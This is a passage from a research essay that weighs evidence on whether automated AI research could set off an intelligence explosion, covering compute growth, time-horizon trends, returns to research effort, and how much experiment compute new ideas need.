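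#### The length of training runs

Companies have also increased training compute by making training runs longer. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The reason is that a company largely commits to its chips and methods when a run begins. If the model has to be ready on a certain date, starting earlier allows more months of training, but with worse chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T is worth T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. With hardware improving 1.35 times a year and algorithms 3 times, g is ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If AI made algorithms improve 10 times a year, the best length would fall to 4.6 months.

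Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless companies used more chips at once to make up the difference.

### How much past progress came from larger training runs

METR's time horizon is a common measure of how much work AI can do unaided. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while training compute and algorithmic efficiency also grew quickly.

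*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) separated the effect of compute from that of methods by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 family from Meta and the Qwen 2.5 family from Alibaba. Each family comes in several sizes, which differ in compute but share the same methods. The researchers estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

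On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line. The slope was similar for both families, at about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. After the researchers adjusted for how well each model's size matched its training data, a single slope accounted for 95 per cent of the variation within families. But the data covered only two families, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

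Time horizons have grown faster than this relationship predicts from the growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to algorithms, whose efficiency would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year, though the 95 per cent interval is very wide, from about 2-fold to 37-fold. At that central rate, efficiency doubles 1.8 times a year. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is 2.2 doublings, so software supplies about 45 per cent of the total doublings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 46 per cent, with a range of 31 to 71. Davidson and Houlden assume half, and Greenblatt assumes two-thirds.

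The share seems to have risen recently. Chan and colleagues report that since 2024 the time horizon has doubled about every three months, or grown 16-fold a year. If the slope of 0.45 still holds, training runs that grow fivefold a year would lengthen it only about 2.1-fold a year. Better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of almost 8, or about three-quarters of the doublings.

Some of that apparent software progress came from using more compute in a new way. The Llama and Qwen models in the comparison made little use of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of training is growing tenfold every four months. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of a training run, expanding it further requires a larger run.

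Even so, the record is fairly strong evidence that models can improve without final training runs growing at their old pace. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. They were much more capable than GPT-4, and time horizons were growing faster at the end of that period than at the start.

### Software progress also uses compute

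Some of the gains credited to software may still have depended on more hardware. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and experiments used much of it.

Whitfill and colleagues take this possibility to its extreme by replacing research labour with experiment compute, E, in Eth and Davidson's equation for software progress. In the long run, efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If experiment compute stopped growing, software progress would gradually slow toward zero.

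Adding the effect of training compute, C, gives

growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

If C and E grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Halving here means that compute takes twice as long to double, so it doubles each year instead of quadrupling.

This model assumes that labour has no effect on progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which labour has two-thirds of the weight in software research and experiment compute has one-third. In that version, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had grown by a factor of only 1.6 a year, much more slowly than its compute.

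Automated researchers could change that result. With the same weights, if compute grew 2x a year instead of 4x, research labour would have to grow about 7x a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. No company could hire that fast, but AI labour might grow that quickly for a time. The calculation assumes that labour keeps its value however scarce compute becomes, an assumption that people who expect a low ceiling would reject.

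### What a slowdown does to the forecasts

To see how much a slowdown could matter, Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025, into compute. The projected compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. The researchers then applied their rule that time horizons grow in proportion.

If the old compute trend continued, models would complete month-long tasks with a 50 per cent success rate in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033, and it would delay an 80 per cent success rate by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives one year late, and one due in 2032 arrives four years late.

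The delays would be longer if extra compute becomes less useful as models grow, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. Under that assumption, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

So far this forecast looks too slow, even without the predicted slowdown. It extrapolated from the seven-month doubling time, but the recent doubling time is about three months. The model also doesn't account for this change, because it allows time horizons to grow faster only if compute does. The forecast may still be right that less compute would slow progress, but its dates are now mostly obsolete.

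### When AI could complete months-long projects

Chan and colleagues extrapolate the three-month doubling time and find that AI systems would complete tasks several months long by mid-2028, which would cover many AI research projects. They call such extrapolations tentative. The 19 months from December 2026 to mid-2028 allow a little over six doublings, which would make the time horizon about 80 times as long.

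Larger training runs would account for only a small part of this increase. Growing fivefold a year, they would be about 13 times as large by mid-2028. With the slope of 0.45, that would make the time horizon 3.2 times as long, and better methods would have to lengthen it by a further factor of 25. If final training runs stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, the milestone would be delayed only until early 2029.

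The delay could be much longer if less compute also slowed the search for better methods. Combining Whitfill and colleagues' results with the three-month trend gives an estimate of what would happen if compute growth halved in December 2026.

| Compute growth | Time for the time horizon to double | Months-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 3 months | mid-2028 |
| Halves, with no effect on software progress | 3.5 months | autumn 2028 |
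| Halves, and software depends on both labour and compute | 5.5 months | autumn 2029 |
| Halves, and software depends on compute alone | 6 months | early 2030 |

A halving that soon would be a severe slowdown. A company that has been quadrupling its compute each year would only double it, which is slower than chip sales are growing now. If growth halved at the start of 2028 instead, the milestone would be delayed by only about six months, to the end of that year, even under the most pessimistic assumption in the table.

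The choice of trend matters about as much. METR's own estimate, which *Efficiency vs Capability* uses, is that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the same six doublings would take until early 2029 even without a slowdown.

Reaching the milestone wouldn't mean that AI could do all AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses the spread of task lengths among 96 METR tasks to estimate how much work a longer time horizon automates. Its central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. At that rate, by mid-2028 people would be needed for less than 1 per cent of the work that needs them now, or about 6 per cent if the time horizon grew half as fast. At the low end of the paper's range, those shares would be 10 and 32 per cent. In these estimates, a task counts as automated once a model succeeds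 at it half the time, and AI research is assumed to have the same mix of task lengths as METR's software tasks.

A company that wanted to leave AI systems working without supervision would need a success rate higher than 50 per cent. If the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability were a fifth as long as at 50 per cent, the 80 per cent horizon would reach any given length 2.3 doublings later. That would add about seven months at the present pace, or 14 months if progress were half as fast.

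## Whether software gains can outrun diminishing returns on fixed hardware

If AI takes over research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up only when the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. Most central estimates of r for AI software are somewhat above 1, but they are based on data from years when researchers were also getting much more hardware.

### Estimates from past research

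In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research labour. They approximated labour by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. The table also includes an older estimate for computer chess, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists alongside theirs.

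| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That range covers statistical uncertainty, but the number of authors may also be a poor measure of labour. For example, a count of computer-vision authors leaves out the translation researchers who invented the transformer, which people later used to recognise images. If the labour that contributed to language models had doubled twice as often as the number of authors did, r would be 0.95 instead of 1.89. If it had doubled less often than the number of authors, r would be higher.

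Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. An experiment could add researchers while holding compute fixed, which has never happened in the history of AI.

### How quickly progress would speed up

Chan and colleagues calculated what these values would mean if AI had fully automated research and nothing else limited progress. Averaging over the three subfields gives 1.40 for λ, the exponent on research labour, and 1.01 for β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^0.39, where A is efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency makes progress 31 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about eight and a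 half doublings, or 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same starting pace, the acceleration takes longer.

| r | Efficiency gain before the pace is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (language models) | 130-fold | 1.2 years |
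| 1.39 (from the averages) | 4,000-fold | 1.9 years |
| 1.26 (computer vision) | 70,000-fold | 2.5 years |

These times reflect only the feedback loop, because the calculation starts at today's pace. If full automation immediately made progress eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's middle case, one more doubling would take less than three weeks and bring the pace to ten times today's.

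The calculation also assumes that r stays constant while efficiency grows several hundredfold. Davidson and Houlden expect r to fall steadily to zero as software nears its limits, which Davidson puts about ten tenfold gains away. If r fell this way in Chan and colleagues' calculation, it would drop below 1 after about a 600-fold gain, and the pace would peak at about four times today's.

Chan and colleagues think r could be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements to post-training and to the tools around a model. But r could be lower on fixed hardware if some of the measured gains depended on growing compute. The estimates for AI are based on training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

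### Doing more of the work and doing it more cheaply

Measuring research labour with a single number implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability* points out that, on that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first.

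In this model, software can improve in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and in efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. An explosion, which here means any self-sustaining acceleration with fixed chips and staff, requires both to improve quickly.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks and efficiency grows without limit. The company soon has all the work it could want on that half, but people still have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, research could never exceed 5.9 times what the staff could do alone.

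Now suppose efficiency stays the same while AI learns to do more tasks. If the company has 3,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 6,000 more, its total research can't exceed the work of 9,000 people. Automating another task only divides the same chips among more tasks. Greater efficiency, by contrast, increases the number of AI researchers the chips can run, much as population growth adds to a workforce.

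Let a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raise efficiency by η per cent and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. With λ and β as before, and σ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, an explosion requires

r_E = λη / β > 1 and r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition, r_E, requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double the work a chip can do. The capability condition, r_C, requires each doubling to automate enough tasks to more than double the limit set by the remaining human work. In the long run, the lower of the two numbers determines whether progress speeds up. AI does not have to automate every task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

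#### Estimating the two conditions

Both numbers can be estimated from growth rates. For r_E, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research labour. In logarithmic terms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, or about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold annual growth, which gives an r_E of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

To estimate r_C, Tadepalli uses the growth in METR's time horizon, counting only the part due to software. At that rate, the share of work that needs people shrinks by about 70 per cent a year. This gives an r_C of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. On this estimate, the capability condition is met by a much wider margin, though its range also includes values below 1.

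Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of input values from their ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the sets. Only efficiency was too slow in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

An explosion in this sense could also be very gradual. If r stayed at 1.07, λ were 1 and efficiency doubled every 4.5 months at first, progress would take more than seven years to become ten times as fast. By then efficiency would have grown more than 10¹⁵-fold, far beyond Davidson's estimate of the physical limit. Compressing years of progress into months would require r to be well above 1.

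#### Why the rate of efficiency progress matters most

In the model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for knowing all the other inputs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 combines four estimates of efficiency growth. The last column shows the r_E that each estimate would give on its own.

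| Evidence | Efficiency growth per year | r_E |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on the scale of training, 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

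Tadepalli gives the top row half the weight because it measures inference efficiency. That row covers few models and a short period, so each of the other rows gets a sixth.

The bottom row comes from a study in which researchers retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over 11 years, but all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. An r_E of 0.10 is probably too low for a company with a large fixed stock of chips, because it could look for methods suited to that scale. However, the company would no longer gain efficiency from ever larger training runs.

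The growth of research labour is also uncertain. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading AI companies, but research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year. Using that figure would raise r_E to about 4.4. The right choice depends on how much the leading companies' progress relies on outside ideas.

### Adding compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so the 49 per cent figure does not account for whether automated researchers would have enough hardware to test their ideas.

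The paper gives a growth rate for research inputs that includes experiment compute. It weights compute at two-thirds and labour at one-third, with compute spending growing 3.7-fold a year. Including compute raises the growth rate of research inputs from 0.86 to 1.15 a year. This lowers r_E from 1.07 to 0.80, because labour explains less of past progress if compute explains more of it.

Even 0.80 depends on the assumption that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs at the same rate as it adds researchers. If the necessary experiments took as much compute as before, only labour would grow on fixed chips. Labour has one-third of the weight, so r_E would fall to about 0.27, and progress would slow sharply as ideas got harder to find. The same growth rate of efficiency can therefore give either a slight acceleration or a rapid slowdown, depending on how experiments are treated.

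Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the overall strength of the feedback from better models to faster progress, with fewer assumptions about individual tasks. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, write that the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. Tadepalli's paper derives that link from assumptions about tasks, so its ranges probably understate the uncertainty.

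Cunningham and Whitfill find no overwhelming evidence that data or any kind of compute is a bottleneck, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates a loose first draft. Chan and colleagues, drawing on the same work, conclude that AI had not yet made researchers productive enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

### Whether so many researchers could work at once

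The usual equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Economists have tested it on research that grew by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply the workforce by a thousand within months.

Trammell argues that past growth rates can rule out an explosion more easily than establish one. If efficiency has grown more slowly than research inputs, automated research on fixed chips won't accelerate. If it has grown faster, the difficulty of working in parallel could still hold AI researchers back.

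Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. But developers can alter a model much more freely than anyone can alter a person, and Trammell expects that they will eventually build teams of models that are more varied than human teams.

Researchers could measure the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. Trammell's example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The fixed deadline separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas over time.

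### The time each round of improvement takes

Even with a high value of r, progress also can't accelerate without limit if each round of improvement takes a minimum amount of time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time. It runs from when an AI system starts work on an improvement to when an improved system can take over the research.

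The usual equation sets this time to zero, which is why efficiency became infinite after about 145 days in the earlier example with r at 1.5. Suppose instead that the AI researchers keep finding better methods, but the company can replace those researchers with an improved model only every 90 days. Efficiency is then 3.3 times its starting level after 90 days, compared with 18 times in the usual equation. It is 16 times after 180 days and about 2,700 times after 360 days.

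Each 90-day round in this example brings a larger gain than the last, so progress accelerates. But efficiency never becomes infinite, because each round adds a finite amount and only a finite number of rounds can fit into any period unless they keep getting shorter. Ord concludes that when rounds take time, growth is normally faster than exponential but does not become infinite in a finite time.

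#### Training runs of three months or more

Training a new model is probably the longest part of a software-only round, and Chan and colleagues say it can take three months or more.

One way round this is to improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, which takes less time than training a new one. A company can also improve the scaffolding around a model, sometimes in seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains soon if everything else stays the same. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding would still have the same model underneath.

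The other way, which Eth and Davidson propose, is to use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. On the same chips, a nine-day run uses a tenth of the compute of a 90-day run, so methods must be ten times as efficient to produce an equally good model. Chan and colleagues calculate that the acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17 if training runs had to become ten times shorter as the pace rose tenfold. This assumes that runs could get that short.

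A company would have good reason to shorten its training runs anyway. If hardware were fixed and software improved ten times as fast as tripling every year, the best length for a run under the 1/g rule would be about a month.

Nobody knows how far either approach can go. Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and suggests requiring AI companies to report theirs, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

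#### What a minimum generation time would do to growth

If each round multiplied AI's abilities by a constant factor, progress would accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then slow as the software approached its limits. Ord finds this sequence plausible. An estimate of r taken during the accelerating phase could not be used to predict when that phase would end.

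Short-term measurements have a similar weakness. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, the usual equation would suggest that it would reach infinity by a finite date. But the same figures fit a curve that accelerates forever and is still finite at every date. Ord therefore treats a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but also wants to know how r is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

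The models described here mostly track efficiency, but AI systems could also become more intelligent, so Ord regards the models as something like a lower bound on what automated research could achieve. Still, in a podcast interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that self-improving AI probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

Progress could be dangerously fast even if it didn't keep accelerating. If automation made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Sustaining that pace on fixed hardware would require research inputs to keep growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which depends on whether researchers can continue to test them.

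## Whether more thinking and smaller experiments can replace large ones

Automated researchers with plenty of time to think but few chips would have to learn more from each experiment, or run smaller ones. Economists have studied how AI companies divide their spending between staff and chips for signs that this is possible. The history of particular inventions gives more direct evidence on how large experiments have to be.

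### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the compute used for research, and the price of renting that compute.

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. If companies can easily use compute in place of people, they should have responded by using far more compute per employee. If they can't, the mix should have changed less. The equation for measuring this response is

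ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is pay, p is the price of a unit of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company with σ at 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and one with σ at 2 uses four times as much. The equation assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and employees that gets their research done.

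With research compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and staff strong substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would not speed up progress.

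They repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The near-frontier results always indicate that labour and compute are complements. The raw-compute results are less stable, and changing how compute prices are calculated moves the elasticity of substitution (σ) just below 1. Even then, compute would hardly be a bottleneck, because with equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.89 caps progress at about 300 times today's pace.

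### Why the two results differ

The same purchases can suggest that compute and labor are substitutes or complements, depending on what counts as the input. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, while a company's training compute and research compute both grow 1,000-fold and its staff grows 3.3-fold. Compute per employee has then grown about 300-fold in response to a tenfold price change, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 2.5.

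But a full-size test now takes 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much relative to pay. The company can run as many of these tests as before, but the number per employee has fallen 3.3-fold. A 3.3-fold fall in response to a 100-fold rise in relative price implies an elasticity of about 0.26.

The weakest part of the study is its figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on this, so they assumed that every company in every year spent one dollar on research for every three on training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in their data. They warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed a lot.

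Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending implies a ratio of about nine to one instead of one to three. This difference would not matter if it were a constant factor, because the factor would cancel out.

A changing ratio is a bigger problem, and OpenAI's ratio probably changed soon after the study period. Its 2024 R&D compute budget would have covered about 13 training runs the size of GPT-4.5's, while its projected 2025 budget would have covered at least 23 runs the size of GPT-5's.

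Accounting for the size of training runs lowers the study's estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero. This is an argument for the near-frontier version, because the estimate shouldn't change if raw compute is the right input. But the study calculates research compute from training compute, so the two always rise and fall together in its data, and adding training compute to the equation was bound to absorb much of the variation, whatever the true elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

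### What would have to be true for an explosion

In the earlier equation, efficiency (A) grows at a rate proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is research labour. Whitfill and Wu replace R with a combination of labour and compute, then ask under what conditions growth would become explosive if AI could do all the research and hardware stayed fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
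|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by the weight on labour is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find as software improves |

With an elasticity above 1, the growing number of AI researchers can eventually make up for the fixed compute, so only the returns to research effort (r) matter. With an elasticity of exactly 1, progress still depends partly on compute. Ho and Whitfill put labour's weight at about a third, so r would have to be above 3, but their central estimates of r are all below 2.

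If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, research effort on a fixed amount of hardware reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case, human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

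These conditions depend on the assumption that a fixed stock of chips always supports the same amount of experimentation. If better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, growth is explosive whenever r is above 1, regardless of the elasticity. Whether useful experiments come to need less compute can therefore matter more than the elasticity, which the study was designed to measure.

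### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

Efficiency gains wouldn't allow more experiments if each useful one had to use a fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute, such as 1 per cent. In Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson argues against this, noting that near-frontier experiments became scarcer for ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. At Epoch AI's growth rates for the largest training runs and the world's stock of AI compute, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run falls by a third each year, leaving about an eighth as many after five years.

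This history is less informative about the leading companies, whose compute has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI's total compute grew much more in 2024 and 2025 than the compute used in most leading training runs, so it could probably run several times as many near-frontier experiments at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2024. AI progress also sped up during that time, so the speedup is poor evidence that companies can do without such experiments.

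A company could also make full-size tests use less compute by not building a more capable model for a while. If efficiency tripled, it could train an equally good model with a third of the compute and run three times as many tests of that size. This would delay its next advance in capability, but the extra tests might make that advance larger.

### How researchers extrapolate from small runs

Researchers usually test an idea on a series of small models, plot the results, and extend the curve to larger ones. Such a curve is called a scaling law, and a common form is

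L = L₀ + k · C^(−b)

Here L is the model's prediction error, C is training compute, and L₀ is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Fitting the curve to the small runs gives k and b. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured b at about 0.093 for a modern transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 19 per cent of the remaining avoidable error.

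A better method can lower the whole curve or make it steeper. If it reduces k without changing b, it saves the same proportion of compute at every size, so a small test measures the saving correctly. If it raises b, the proportion saved grows with the size of the run.

Suppose a method makes small runs 1.5 times as efficient, and this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In a run a million times larger, the method makes training 96 times as efficient. If the factor grew 1.8-fold with each tenfold increase instead of doubling, the figure would be 51. Researchers can discover from small runs that a method improves with scale, but a slight error in measuring how fast it improves greatly changes the gain they predict for a large run.

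Small runs misled researchers in at least one important case. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan derived a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training data, but it put too much into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers replaced it with the Chinchilla rule, which increases model size and training data in equal proportion. Later studies traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team used.

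Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule are similarly efficient within the range of sizes that Kaplan tested, but that the Chinchilla rule is 3.7 times as efficient for a typical large run of 2023. Kaplan's team could have seen few signs of this gap without larger experiments or a more careful analysis of the small ones. It's unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, so the mistake may have wasted less compute than the gap implies.

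### Which ideas work only at scale

Gundlach's team wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small transformers, the improvements they tested from that period increased efficiency less than tenfold in total, and most increased it less than twofold on their own.

The team then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design they replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. When the team extended the curves to the compute of a typical large model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency.

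Counted in doublings, that switch and the Chinchilla rule supplied 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could account for. (The 6,930-fold figure quoted in the previous section comes from an earlier version of the paper.) For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be just 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that researchers might miss ideas that work badly in small runs. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, so the 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap with transformers. They didn't test improvements in training data or any method developed after 2023.

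However, the experiments also support the case for smaller experiments. The transformer's advantage already grew with model size among models that a university could afford to train, so researchers who compared several sizes would have had reason to expect much larger gains at scale.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) directly tested five methods at two model sizes. The table gives each method's compute multiplier; a value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

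| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (tell the model where each word is) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention (a faster way to do the same arithmetic) | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (makes each word take account of fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

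A team with only the smaller model would have overrated the methods in the first three rows and probably rejected the other two. Even at the larger size, multi-query and sparse attention didn't improve training, so the experiment doesn't show that they eventually would. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after about a twelfth of the usual training. Multi-query attention is valuable mainly because it makes finished models much faster to run, which a test of training efficiency doesn't measure.

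One of the team reviewed this work and the earlier literature for Epoch AI in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), which estimates that ideas needing a lot of compute have supplied perhaps 99 per cent of all efficiency gains. The figure depends on how one counts gains that multiply. The team's estimates for the transformer, sparse attention and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each word) are roughly 30-fold, 6-fold and 8-fold, which multiply to about ten and a half doublings. The 3.5-fold gain from ideas that work at any size adds almost two more. Counted in doublings, the compute-dependent share is therefore about 85 per cent, close to Gundlach's 88.

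Josephson also answers Davidson's point about the past decade by arguing that leading companies may need few full-size tests because their "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments of this size can show which ideas improve with scale, and only companies with a lot of compute can run them in large numbers. On this view, a company with a large fixed stock of chips could keep finding important ideas, while a small laboratory would struggle.

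### How much compute past inventions needed

Researchers don't necessarily need large experiments to discover an idea that gives its largest gains at scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each, Barnett estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments took and how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

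The transformer is the most striking case. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, trained all its models on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. All the experiments in the paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its full speed could do in a little over a day.

In the earlier example, a million automated researchers shared 690,000 chips, and each waited about 300 years to run a test one-hundredth the size of GPT-4.5's training run. With the same chips, each researcher could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper about every two days. The required size of an experiment therefore matters far more to automated researchers than a moderate change in the number of chips.

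Barnett also asked which of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation in total. Most of these were ways to do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so testing them didn't require training a whole model, though it could require many chips for a short time.

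Among innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. OpenAI's 870,000 R&D chips at the end of 2025 could support 870 projects of that size at once.

The largest training runs have grown about twice as fast as the experiments behind a typical published innovation, so those experiments have shrunk by about half each year relative to the largest runs. This is evidence that useful experiments don't have to stay a fixed fraction of the largest run.

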